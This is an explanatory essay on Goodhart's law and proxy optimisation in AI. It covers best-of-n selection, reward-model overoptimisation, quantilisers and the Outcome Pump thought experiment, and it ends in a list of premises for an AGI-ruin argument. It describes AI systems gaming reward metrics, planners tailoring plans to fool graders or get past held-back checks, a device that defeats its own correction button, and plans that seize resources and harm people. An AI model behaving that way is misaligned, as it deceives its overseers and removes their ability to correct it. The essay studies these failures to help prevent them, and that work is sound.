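# Optimising a Fixed Metric and Caring About It: Where Dangerous AI Planning Comes From

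## Fixed metrics, plans and the meanings of "caring"

Companies, governments and computer programs often pursue a goal using a number that stands in for it. IBM once paid its programmers by the line of code, according to Arbital's AI alignment article *Goodhart's Curse*. A line count is a rough guide to work done, since a bigger job usually takes more lines. But once pay depends on the count, a programmer can earn more by writing fifty lines where ten would do, and the count becomes a worse guide.

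Something similar can happen when an AI system uses a score to choose its actions. Most alignment researchers agree that such a system can score well while doing something nobody wanted, and that if the system is capable enough, the result could be much worse than bloated software. They disagree about where the danger comes from. Some think a powerful enough search for high scores will produce it, even without a motive. Others think it starts when a system is trying to get the high score. Much of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "care", which has at least three meanings in this debate.

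### Goodhart's law

The general pattern is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist and former Chief Adviser to the Bank of England. In the early 1970s, central banks began to target the money supply because they wanted to control inflation and could not do so directly. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975, many of these relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account posted on a central-banking blog, Goodhart recalls being struck that the breakdown seemed worst for exactly the measures the authorities had chosen to control, although the oil shock and high inflation could explain some loosening everywhere.

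Goodhart said at a conference in Sydney in July 1975 that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography lists his paper "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" as the first to mention Goodhart's law. By his own account, he meant it as a joke, based on limited observation and no deeper theory. He told the interviewer for Radix UK's *Big data* that he is "better known for a throwaway line in a speech" than for his academic articles.

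Most people now know Goodhart's law in a shorter form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Goodhart’s Law*, a FORRT glossary entry for researchers, traces that sentence to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about the audit of British universities in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997). The Cambridge mathematician McIntyre (2000) notes that she was following an essay on accountability by Keith Hoskin.

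In these older cases, people game the measure. Banks can invent new kinds of financial asset that fall outside the official definition of money. Goodhart adds that authorities who have announced a target want to report that they met it, so they may overlook the manipulation that lets them do so. These cases therefore do not show whether a measure would also fail when nobody involved wants a high reading.

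### Targets, metrics and pressure

The *target* is what the designers or users of a system want, such as useful software, low inflation or a correct answer. (In Strathern's sentence, "target" refers to the number instead.) The *metric*, or proxy, is the measurable score that takes the target's place. It is *fixed* if it stays the same while the search exploits it. Arbital gives the example of a rule that banks must hold capital reserves of 3 per cent, under one particular definition of "reserves". Accountants then satisfy the rule by rearranging balance sheets. A regulator who rewrote the definition after every new trick would no longer be using a fixed metric.

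A metric can mislead a search when it ranks options differently from the target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the problem in AI training, calls this reward misspecification. It often happens because the metric leaves something out, as a line count leaves out whether the program runs. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that a strong search will then give up any amount of what was left out for a tiny gain in the score, because the score doesn't count the loss.

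A *plan* is a course of action that a system considers or follows to bring something about. A *policy* is broader, a rule that gives an action for every situation the system might meet. A chess player's plan might be to trade queens and win the endgame, while her policy is her whole way of playing. A *reward* is one kind of metric, a number that a training process attaches to behaviour and uses to adjust the policy so that behaviour with a high number becomes more likely.

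*Argmax* means choosing the highest-scoring of all available options. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how this can go wrong. A system can give three answers to a question, and each answer's score is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature that the scorer happens to reward.

| Answer | How often the system gives it | True quality | Score |
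|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Of the two common answers, the score correctly ranks A above B. But argmax picks C, the worst of the three, because C has so much of the irrelevant feature.

*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a process selects for high scores, and the same table shows why it matters. Someone who takes a single answer at random gets C one time in fifty. With the same flawed metric, someone who draws a hundred answers and keeps the top scorer gets C about 87 per cent of the time, because C scores highest whenever it is drawn.

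### Where a metric can act

An AI system can meet a metric at three points: when someone picks among its outputs, while training shapes it, and when it plans.

Picking among outputs is the simplest method. A person or program scores finished answers and keeps the best, as in the table. The system that wrote the answers need not contain any information about the score, and the number of candidates directly measures the optimisation pressure.

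Training searches over policies by nudging the system, many thousands of times, towards behaviour that earned more reward. Although nobody lists and compares the possible policies, Arbital points out that these small steps still amount to a selection from a very large space, and that they follow errors in the score as readily as real improvements. The standard example is an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. *Take Goodhart Seriously* recounts that the agent got reward for passing checkpoints and learned to circle endlessly collecting it instead of finishing the race. Researchers call this *specification gaming*, which means scoring well by an unintended solution, whatever the motive. The circling shows that the reward shaped the agent's behaviour, but not whether anything inside the trained agent represented the reward or aimed at it.

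A system that plans by a metric contains that metric. It predicts how each candidate plan would score and acts on those predictions, even in situations its designers never saw. If it also has a good model of whoever does the scoring, it can work out what would fool them.

A single product can involve all three. Suppose a company trains a coding assistant with rewards for passing tests, and the assistant then plans its work around what will pass the tests. The company runs it ten times on each job and ships the version that passes the most. If the shipped program passes every test but does nothing useful, any of the three might be the cause. The company would fix a training problem by repairing the reward, a planning problem by changing what the assistant is trying to do, and a selection problem by drawing fewer candidates.

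### Three positions

One position is that searching for high scores on a metric is dangerous by itself. Arbital calls this danger "Goodhart's Curse", a term coined by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. It combines Goodhart's law with a statistical effect, the tendency for the best-looking of many options to be one whose value was overestimated. A powerful agent that is "neutrally optimizing" a metric will therefore tend to choose options where the metric overstates the target. The entry compares this to a genie that grants a wish disastrously. The genie needs no malice and need not know what the wisher meant. It looks for very high scores, which is where mistakes in the wording of the wish collect. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) draws the same conclusion from research on reward hacking, saying that the gap between score and quality widens with optimisation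 pressure and is a property of the proxy, "not the optimizer's intent". If that is right, the natural safeguard is to limit the pressure. *Take Goodhart Seriously* recommends this, arguing that nobody can locate in advance the point where more optimisation starts to do harm.

Arbital, which supports this position, concedes that nobody has convincingly written out the exact conditions under which the curse applies. In some simple cases, where the metric and the target rise together and the errors are well behaved, taking the highest score is the best available strategy and works well. A poor choice from a table of three options is also not a catastrophe, so supporters still need to explain how search leads from one to the other.

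A rival position holds that the missing ingredient is a motive. Everybody compares a few plans by some rough inner score and takes the best, but someone choosing a holiday this way is not looking for the brochure that would deceive her most. A system that plans only to get a high score does have reason to look for the most deceptive option, and greater intelligence makes it better at finding one. The alignment researcher Alex Turner calls planning with this motive grader-optimisation. Work on Goodhart's law gives some support for treating it separately. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four variants of the law, and *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* credits them with separating harmless drift in a proxy from optimisation that seeks out the gap between the proxy and the goal. The obvious objection is that a blind search might find the same plan, which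 would do the same damage if someone carried it out.

The remaining position is that the answer depends on what "care" means, and here there are three senses to keep apart.

In the *behavioural* sense, a system cares about an outcome if it reliably steers towards it despite obstacles, whatever happens inside it. The alignment researcher Nate Soares uses the word this way. A thermostat cares about room temperature in this sense, but only weakly. It turns up the heating when someone opens a window, but it can do nothing if the boiler breaks.

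In the *motivational* sense, a system cares about an outcome only if that outcome is its internal reason for making and choosing plans. Two employees on commission may have the same sales figures even though one plans her day around the commission and the other around what her customers need.

The researchers Sahil and Abram Demski describe *integrated* care as concern that stays in working contact with the person or thing cared about, often across many people and processes. For example, a parent notices a fever that was on no checklist, and a doctor, a teacher or a grandparent may notice what the parent misses.

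The choice of sense can change the verdict on the same machine. A strong chess program cares about winning in the behavioural sense, because it keeps finding ways to win when its opponent tries to stop it. Whether it cares in the motivational sense depends on how it works inside, and nobody would say it cares about anything in the integrated sense. The choice also affects how much the other two positions disagree. If caring is behavioural, a search that keeps finding ways round obstacles to a high score already cares about the score, and the two positions have little left to argue over. If caring is motivational, a search could optimise the score without caring about it, and to find out whether it cares, someone has to look inside the system or find a situation in which different motives would lead to different behaviour.

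### Four questions for any case

Theorists have debated this through particular cases, ranging from a bare selection rule to the AI agents of 2026. Four questions help identify what they disagree about in each case, and IBM's programmers are an easy example to try them on first.

1. *What is the metric?* The number of lines of code. The target was useful software.
2. *What does the searching?* The programmers do, each looking for ways to make a program longer.
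3. *Does anything care about the metric, and in what sense?* The programmers steer towards a high count, and would probably find a way round a rule against blank lines, so they care about it in the behavioural sense. Their motive is the pay, and the count matters to them only as a route to it. Nobody has integrated care for a line count.
4. *What makes the result dangerous and not merely disappointing?* Here, nothing does. The software is bloated, a manager can find that out by reading it, and the company can change the pay rule next month. It would be another matter if the programmers could keep the manager from finding out, or stop the company from changing the rule.

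## Picking the best of many answers by a score

Picking among finished answers shows the effect of search almost in isolation. In *best-of-n* sampling, a language model writes n answers to the same request, and the one that a separate scorer rates highest is returned. The scorer is often a *reward model*, a second neural network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which one they would prefer.

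The metric is the scorer's number, and the target is an answer that people would really be glad to have. The search consists of drawing answers and comparing their scores. In the pure case, the model has not been trained on the scores and writes just as it would if nobody were scoring. (Companies often do train on them as well, which makes the product a mixture.) A line of code does the comparison, so nothing in the system cares about the score in the motivational sense. The system hardly cares in the behavioural sense either, because if someone deleted the top answer, the code would return the runner-up but could not look for a way to get the deleted one back. If the chosen answers still go wrong, then selection on a flawed metric is enough to cause this, and the only remaining question is how much damage it does.

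### The optimiser's curse

Suppose each answer has a true value V and receives a score S = V + X, where X is an error that averages zero for any given answer. The winning answer's score will still be too high on average. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimiser's curse* in 2006.

To prove this, we hold the true values of the n answers fixed and call the best answer B. The winner's score is at least as high as B's, because the winner has the highest score. B's score equals B's value on average, because the scorer is fair, and B's value is at least as high as the winner's. So the winner's score is on average at least as high as its value, and strictly higher if errors ever put a worse answer on top. This holds regardless of who wrote the answers or why.

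Arbital compares this with an auction in which everyone bids their honest but imprecise estimate of an item worth $10. The winner probably guessed too high. It also gives an example where some estimates are much rougher than others. Five actions are each worth $10, with estimates typically off by $2. Another five would each lose $20, with estimates typically off by $100. Someone who takes the action with the highest estimate will pick one of the bad five about nine times in ten, because only those estimates can be far too high.

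Suppose value and error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The score is their sum, so it has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws is 3.24 on average, so the best score among 1,000 answers is on average about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. Value and error have the same distribution, so each contributes an average of about 2.3 to that score.

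| Answers drawn | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value | True value of the best answer in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

As the batch grows, the winner's score overstates its true value by more, but the true value rises too. A worse scorer slows that rise without reversing it. If value and error are normally distributed, the share of the winner's score that reflects true value equals the variance of the value divided by the combined variance of value and error. If the error's standard deviation is 3 instead of 1, that share is only a tenth, so the best of 1,000 answers scores about 10.2 but is worth about 1.0, which is still better than an answer picked at random.

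Smith and Winkler proposed marking down high estimates by the right amount, which in the table means halving them. Arbital objects that this requires accurate knowledge of how large the errors are, and that a wide search will find the places where that knowledge is wrong. Here, halving every score would leave the same answer with the highest score, so the discount would make the person choosing less disappointed but wouldn't change the choice.

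### When harder selection stops helping

The normal distribution makes extreme errors very rare. Fewer than one in a hundred of the draws that exceed four standard deviations also exceed five. A very high score therefore most likely comes from a good answer with an error in its favour, because a huge error alone would be rarer. Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, worked out what happens when large errors are more common.

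A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than every exponential curve e^(−tx), however small t is. Examples include financial returns and Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which looks much like a bell curve in the middle. The largest of 1,000 errors from that t-distribution is typically more than 10, and the largest of a million is typically more than 100. The largest of a million values from a standard normal distribution is typically just under 5. When a score's errors are heavy-tailed, the top-scoring answer in a big enough batch is the one with an extreme error, and its true value is about the same as that of an answer picked at random.

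Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give exact conditions. They model selection as accepting only answers whose score V + X is at least t, and then let t grow. The average true value of the accepted answers falls back to the plain average of all answers if four things hold:

- V and X are independent.
- V has a finite average.
- X is *subexponential*, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. When the sum of two errors is very large, one of them is almost always responsible for nearly all of it. In symbols, P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) approaches 2 as x grows.
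- Very high values are much rarer than very high errors. In symbols, tᵖ · P(V > t) / P(X > t) approaches 0 for some p greater than 1.

Mild selection can still help under these conditions. In the example that Thomas and Kwa plot, the average value first rises, then falls back as errors increasingly determine which answers rank highest. But they also proved that the average value grows without limit if V has no upper limit and is independent of the error, and the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential, as it does for a normal or bounded error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, separately proved that Goodhart's law depends critically on the tail of the gap between goal and measure, and that a long tail can make optimisation counterproductive.

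These results partly supply the conditions that Arbital admitted nobody had written out. But they assume independence, which Thomas and Kwa agree real cases violate. Ambitious plans, for example, probably vary more in value than modest ones and are also harder to judge. A reviewer of their post calls the assumption implausible because metrics usually work in familiar situations and fail elsewhere. Smiling faces, for instance, are a good sign of happy people, but not in a world that contains more model faces than people.

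Even a fair scorer with well-behaved errors can fail if those errors depend on how good the answer is. Kwa and colleagues describe a scorer that rates very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes normally distributed errors on middling ones. When selection is extreme, almost all the highest scores go to middling answers with large lucky errors, because excellent answers are rarer than such errors.

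### Four ways for a metric to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) classifies the ways optimisation breaks the link between a metric and its target. Selection alone can cause two of the variants. In *regressional* Goodhart, choosing a high score also selects for errors that raised it, as in the table of normal draws above. In *extremal* Goodhart, selection reaches a region where the old relationship between metric and target no longer holds. The paper's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so its readings no longer predict the damage.

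The other two variants occur only when somebody acts on the world. In *causal* Goodhart, the action breaks the relationship between the metric and the goal. For example, a company that chooses a site by measuring its wind and then crowds it with windmills can slow that wind. *Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. The standard story, which may not be true, is that British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people began to breed them.

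Best-of-n sampling can produce the regressional and extremal variants without any motive. It can produce the causal variant only after someone acts on an answer, and the adversarial variant only if the model that writes the answers is aiming at the score. The classification therefore supports both sides of the dispute about care, because only some proxy failures require an agent that wants a high score. Manheim argues in a follow-up, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, that the variants without an adversary matter particularly for near-term accidents.

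### Can a designer avoid the gap?

An obvious response is to build a metric for which selecting a higher score never lowers the target. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) examined how often such metrics exist in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a metric and a target *hackable* if switching from one policy to another can raise the metric while lowering the target, and *unhackable* if no such switch is possible.

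Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values each clean room equally. A metric that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never scores one clean room above two. A metric that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. Small changes in what the owner wants can matter. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, counting clean rooms is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, counting scores the attic and bedroom, together worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

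The robot has only eight cleaning plans to choose from, but Skalse and colleagues proved that almost no safe metrics remain when policies can also use chance. Suppose a coin decides between a policy that is best by both metric and target and one that is worst by both. Changing the coin's odds produces mixtures of every quality in between. Any other policy scores the same as one of these mixtures on the metric, and the same as one on the target. If those two mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them is better than the policy on one measure and worse on the other. So an unhackable metric must either rank all policies exactly as the target does or treat them all as equal, which makes it useless. The paper extends this result to policies that ignore the past, where this kind of mixing is not available. But for a finite set of policies, a useful unhackable metric that differs from the target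 always exists.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is strict. A dishwashing robot's metric can count as hackable because the robot could solve climate change instead, which would score badly on dishes and very well on human values. A search for clean dishes is unlikely to find that policy. They write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Whether hacking happens in practice depends on which policies the search reaches.

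*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a search that keeps raising its score for as long as it can. People care about several features of the world, the metric counts only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. If the search settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the search could still raise the score by moving resources from an omitted feature to a counted one.

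In one example, a website's total value is the sum of its advertising revenue, quality of engagement, variety of content and community well-being. The squares of these four amounts can add up to no more than 100. If none can go below zero, the best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. Maximising a metric that counts only revenue and engagement gives about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. That is an improvement only if the website started with a lower total.

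Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell go further and argue that the loss can grow without limit. Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, rejects the condition they use for this. Roughly, the condition is that nobody can push any feature to infinity, up or down, within the budget and still keep the total value above a fixed level. Neth objects that their theorem implies a large loss only if some omitted feature can fall far enough. He also objects that the condition rules out any view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get, even though metrics can plainly fail when there is such a limit.

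He illustrates the first point with a world that contains only happiness and beauty, and a metric that counts only happiness. In his numbers, full optimisation gives a total value of about 4.25, all of it happiness. A world that began with 3 units of each ends up worse, while one that began with 2 of each ends up slightly better because beauty could not fall below zero.

Neth proposes two conditions instead. First, if every best state of the world contains more than the minimum of some feature the metric omits, then fully optimising the metric cannot reach a best state. Second, if driving some omitted feature to its minimum would always leave things worse than they are now, full optimisation will eventually do net harm. Despite its title, the paper keeps the distinction between metric and target and argues against optimising the metric without limit. It also assumes less about the target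 than earlier work did, because the second condition needs only a ranking of states from better to worse, not an exact measure of value. Neth notes that his results concern the long run and do not show how soon the harm begins.

### What happened with real language models

The clearest measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They worked at OpenAI with models of the GPT-3 generation, which are now very old, but later researchers still build on the design. Measuring a small fall in true quality would take an enormous number of human ratings, which would be expensive, so they replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They called this the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward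 models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they selected the answers that a proxy scored highest and checked their gold scores.

To compare amounts of optimisation, they measured how far selection moved the output away from what the model would normally write. The measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL. It takes the factor by which selection changed the probability of each answer and averages the logarithm of that factor over the answers that the system now gives. For best-of-n it has a simple formula:

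KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula comes from the ranks of the answers, which run from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. One random draw is equally likely to land at any rank, while the best of n lands at rank u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density over best-of-n answers. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. It depends only on n, not on the quality of the scorer, and is about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

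Gao and colleagues found that the proxy score went on rising with more optimisation, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the divergence, two curves fitted the gold score well:

- for best-of-n, gold score = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, where training adjusts the model itself to raise the proxy score, gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, α is how fast true quality rises at first, and β determines how soon it starts to decline. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero, the quality of an unselected answer, at twice that distance. The researchers chose this curve after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it for n up to 60,000.

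Larger proxy models and more training data delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly did better than chance. A larger answer-writing model gained less from selection than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to make them worse, so divergence is a poor way to compare how strongly different methods optimise.

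The simple normal model cannot fully explain the fall in the gold score, because in that model true value always rises with the score. Heavy-tailed errors could explain it, so Kwa and colleagues looked for them in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model and 16,000 answers from a chat model with one of them. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, one was ambiguous, and the search found nothing extreme enough to matter. Their best guess is that the error and the true value were not independent in Gao and colleagues' experiments, because the features that push a score far too high also make the answer worse. They do not rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails, or that a stronger search would find heavy tails in the open models.

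Later work has kept the shape of the curve and studied what shifts it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgement of which answer was better as a stand-in for true quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the peak must depend on how many human comparisons went into the scorer, and examines how far a developer with a given number of comparisons should optimise. Anyone choosing n for a product faces the same question, because an n that is safe with one scorer may be well past the peak with another.

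### How much harm selection can do

So a system that picks the highest-scoring answer can pick worse answers as it chooses from more of them, even though nothing in it wants a high score. This refutes the claim that proxy failure always needs a motive, but does not yet show that the failure is dangerous.

Best-of-n can make a terrible answer at most n times as likely, because it picks from n answers that the model wrote in its ordinary way. If the model writes a disastrous answer once in a billion attempts, the best of 1,000 is disastrous at most once in a million, even if the scorer rates disastrous answers highest. Training has no such limit, because each step starts from the model that the last step produced, and can lead to answers the original model would practically never have written.

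Much of the mathematics also describes wasted effort more than disaster. "Catastrophic Goodhart" means that extreme selection returns something no better, on average, than an unselected answer. One commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objects to the name because a real catastrophe would be far worse than average. Thomas and Kwa note that when value and error are independent, selection never does worse than a random choice.

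Without independence, picking the highest score can do much worse. The lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describe an agent that must cross a stepping stone to reach a large prize. Standing on the stone carries a small penalty, and after each prize the agent has a long wait before it can reach the stone again. Suppose the metric gives a small reward for standing on the stone, because the stone leads to the prize. If the wait is long enough and the prize large enough, the highest-scoring policy stays on the stone for ever and takes the penalty at every step, which is the worst result available. However, this example picks the highest-scoring of all possible policies, not of a few samples.

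The risk therefore depends on how much the selection, rather than the source of the answers, determines the result. Thomas and Kwa imagine getting research out of an AI by drawing random strings of 10,000 bits and keeping one that human judges rate very highly. Almost every such string is gibberish, so finding a highly rated one takes enormous selection pressure, and nothing limits the result to what a sensible author would write. A string that manipulates the judges might pass more easily than good research. Picking the best of a thousand answers from a well-behaved chatbot applies far less pressure.

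A written plan also does nothing until a person or a machine carries it out. Best-of-n shows that a search without a motive can rank a bad plan first, but we can infer little from it about a system that makes its own plans, acts on them and can change them when someone gets in the way.

### Weakening the search

If the trouble comes from the pressure, a designer can reduce the pressure without changing anything else, most simply by drawing fewer answers. Neth similarly recommends, for metrics in general, optimising for a while and stopping when things start to get worse. As he admits, this requires some way of noticing the decline, and people often use a metric precisely because they cannot observe the target.

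Developers who train on a score commonly subtract a penalty for divergence from the original model. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this worked like stopping training early and brought no measurable gain in true quality at a given divergence. Kwa and colleagues proved that for heavy-tailed scores the penalty may give no protection at all. If a model raises the combined probability of outcomes scoring above some huge number t to c/t, for a fixed c, its average score rises by about c however large t is, while its divergence from the original shrinks towards zero as t grows. A model can therefore stay very close to the original on average and still get nearly all its gains from rare, extreme outcomes. The theorem shows that such models exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them.

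A *quantiliser*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, picks at random from a top-scoring fraction of options, such as the top 1%, instead of taking the highest-scoring one. The options come from a baseline that people already trust, such as a model's ordinary output. This limits how much more likely each individual outcome can become than it was under the baseline.

A quantiliser that samples from the top fraction q of options makes each of them 1/q times as likely as it was under the baseline, and makes every other option impossible. No option's probability grows by more than a factor of 1/q, so the expected harm of any kind cannot grow by more than that factor either. With q = 1%, if an ordinary answer does £1 of damage on average, the chosen answer does at most £100 on average. This bound holds however bad the metric is, and nobody has to know where the metric's errors are.

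Best-of-100 also has a limit of 100, by the argument about terrible answers above. The two methods differ when there is enough computing power to draw many more answers. Keeping the best of 100,000 answers raises the limit to 100,000, while a quantiliser that picks at random from the top 1,000 of them stays at about 100. In the normal example this loses little, since a random pick from the top 1% is worth about 1.9 on average, compared with 2.3 for the best of 1,000.

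The guarantee depends on how safe the baseline is. If one ordinary answer in 200 is disastrous, a factor of 100 allows a disaster up to half the time. A quantiliser is also poor at finding answers that the baseline produces once in a million attempts, because it will usually pick a merely good one from the top 1%. Arbital, which groups such ideas under "mild optimisation", adds that a powerful search might find a loophole in whatever definition of mildness the designers write down.

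Another approach is to keep the search strong and test its result. In *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, Jeremy Gillen borrows a method from machine learning, where researchers hold back some of their data and check a trained model on it. A model that does well only on the data it trained on has learned quirks of that data. Gillen suggests describing a goal in more ways than necessary, giving the planner some of the descriptions and holding back the rest for a check. Someone who wants coffee could ask for a hot cup on the desk within five minutes. The held-back descriptions might say that the building's energy use stays normal, that nobody hears a loud noise and that the coffee comes from the cupboard. If a plan gets the coffee but fails the check, the stated goal probably leaves out something important, and the designers should stop and rewrite it.

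For best-of-n, this means choosing an answer by one score and checking it with another that was not used to choose it. The second score helps only if it does not share the first one's mistakes. The check also becomes less reliable if designers keep rewriting the goal until some plan passes, because they are then selecting for passing it. A commenter worries that a list of what people expect a good plan to look like would block clever solutions along with bad ones. Gillen replies that the hidden list should contain only things people actually want.

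The main weakness Gillen identifies is that a planner that knows about the check would look for a plan that gets past the hidden list. His proposed fix changes what the planner aims for instead of weakening its search. The planner should pursue the goal only if the goal passes an honest test, and otherwise prefer to shut down. Best-of-n sampling does not need this fix, because a model that writes its answers without regard to any score has no reason to tailor them to a second one.

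## The outcome pump and the paperclip script

Best-of-n sampling does limited harm because it draws a limited number of answers and the chosen answer does nothing until someone acts on it. In his 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a device with neither limit, which he called the Outcome Pump. It has no mind, and it selects whole futures instead of written answers.

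### A machine that selects futures

The outcome pump contains a small time machine that keeps resetting time until an outcome the user has specified occurs. Someone who sets it for heads and then flips a coin will see heads. If the outcome is too unlikely, the machine breaks down before it occurs.

The user can also give each outcome its own probability of a reset, through a setting that Yudkowsky calls the future function. Let P(o) be the ordinary probability of an outcome o, and r(o) the probability that the machine resets time after it. The chance that o is the outcome that finally stands is then proportional to

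P(o) × (1 − r(o))

If the machine resets 99% of the time after heads and 1% of the time after tails, tails becomes 99 times as likely as heads.

In the essay's main example, the user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and their elderly mother is inside. The pump can't process English but has scanners, so the user holds up a photograph of her for it to match and sets the chance of a reset to fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body high into the air, away from the centre.

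The metric here is the mother's distance from the centre of the building. The user wants her alive and well, but the metric measures neither. It also leaves out her state of mind, since a rescue that terrifies her is worse than one by a firefighter, and any harm to others, including the family dog. If the user forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. With each further patch, the user writes down another judgement they had already made, and the list grows towards a table of verdicts on every possible course of events.

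Yudkowsky points out that a human helper would never think of blowing up the building. People rarely notice the plans they would hate, so "get my mother out" sounds much safer than it is. He concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." His claim is about *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest complete description of something. A complete description of what people value would be very long, and nobody can know in advance which parts a particular wish will need.

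Some readers took the essay to mean that an advanced AI would fail to understand human values. Yudkowsky added a note in May 2024 rejecting that reading. The essay is about how much a system's goal has to include, and a system may predict things that it does not pursue. If someone stored a perfect account of human values in the pump's memory, the pump would still blow up the building unless the future function used that account.

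### The button that nobody presses

The pump has an Emergency Regret Button. Every future function automatically makes a reset almost certain if the user presses the button, which should rule out any future the user hates. In the story, the user reaches for the button after the explosion, and a burning beam falls and crushes them.

The formula explains why the button fails. The button removes futures in which the user presses it, which leaves those in which the user is content and those in which the user is horrified but cannot reach the button. The future function treats both the same, so the button is just another part of a flawed metric.

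IBM's pay rule had disappointing results, but managers could read the bloated code and change the rule. The pump is dangerous because it selects against futures in which anyone corrects it. People would call this resistance to shutdown if an agent did it, but the pump has no wish to keep running and no representation of the user as a person. It cares about distance in the behavioural sense, because it reaches a high value whatever stands in the way, but not in the motivational sense.

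### How hard the pump pushes

One objection to the essay is that a pump requiring only that the mother be outside would usually produce an ordinary rescue, because people escape from burning buildings far more often than explosions hurl them out.

Suppose that, without the pump, there is one chance in a hundred that a rescuer brings her to a spot 20 metres from the centre, and one in a million that an explosion throws her to a spot 80 metres from it. If the pump is equally likely to accept either outcome, the rescue is 10,000 times as likely as the explosion. But if the chance of acceptance grows tenfold with every extra 10 metres, the pump is a million times as likely to accept the explosion, which makes the explosion 100 times as likely as the rescue.

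The disaster therefore depends both on what the metric leaves out and on the user choosing a steep future function. A pump with a flat function behaves more like a quantiliser, because it does not favour the most extreme acceptable outcomes.

A gentle setting helps less when the wish is unlikely to come true. If no rescuer had any real chance of getting in, only strange futures would satisfy even the plain condition "outside the building". The same problem arises with any outcome that would almost never happen by itself, such as the invention of a technology far beyond present science.

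### A successful plan drawn at random

Yudkowsky returned to the pump in a 2021 conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, published as *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty*. He said he used to tell people to picture the paperclip maximiser, a standard example of an AI that pursues only the largest possible number of paperclips, as a malfunctioning time machine whose outputs happen to lead to more paperclips. If building tiny machines that kill the programmers would produce more paperclips, that is a fact about the world, and any strong enough search for paperclips can find it. He granted that the time machine would be more powerful than any AI, because it could in effect buy winning lottery tickets. He used the comparison to stop people from imagining a superintelligence that overlooks options they can see.

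Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave a more explicit version of the argument in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He asks the reader to imagine drawing a plan at random from all the plans that could be written in a formal language, with shorter plans more likely. The reader knows only that the plan would achieve some technological goal far beyond human ability, such as fast whole-brain emulation (running a working copy of a human brain on a computer). Bensinger claims that pressing a button to carry out this plan would very probably kill everyone, even if nobody who hates humans wrote it.

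The argument needs six premises:

1. The goal is so hard that nearly every plan that reaches it must first build up knowledge and technology with many other, dangerous uses.
2. A plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes threats. Researchers call such steps *convergent instrumental strategies*, because they help with almost any goal.
3. These steps harm people, who are made of usable matter, depend on food, water, air and sunlight that have other uses, and might build a rival AI.
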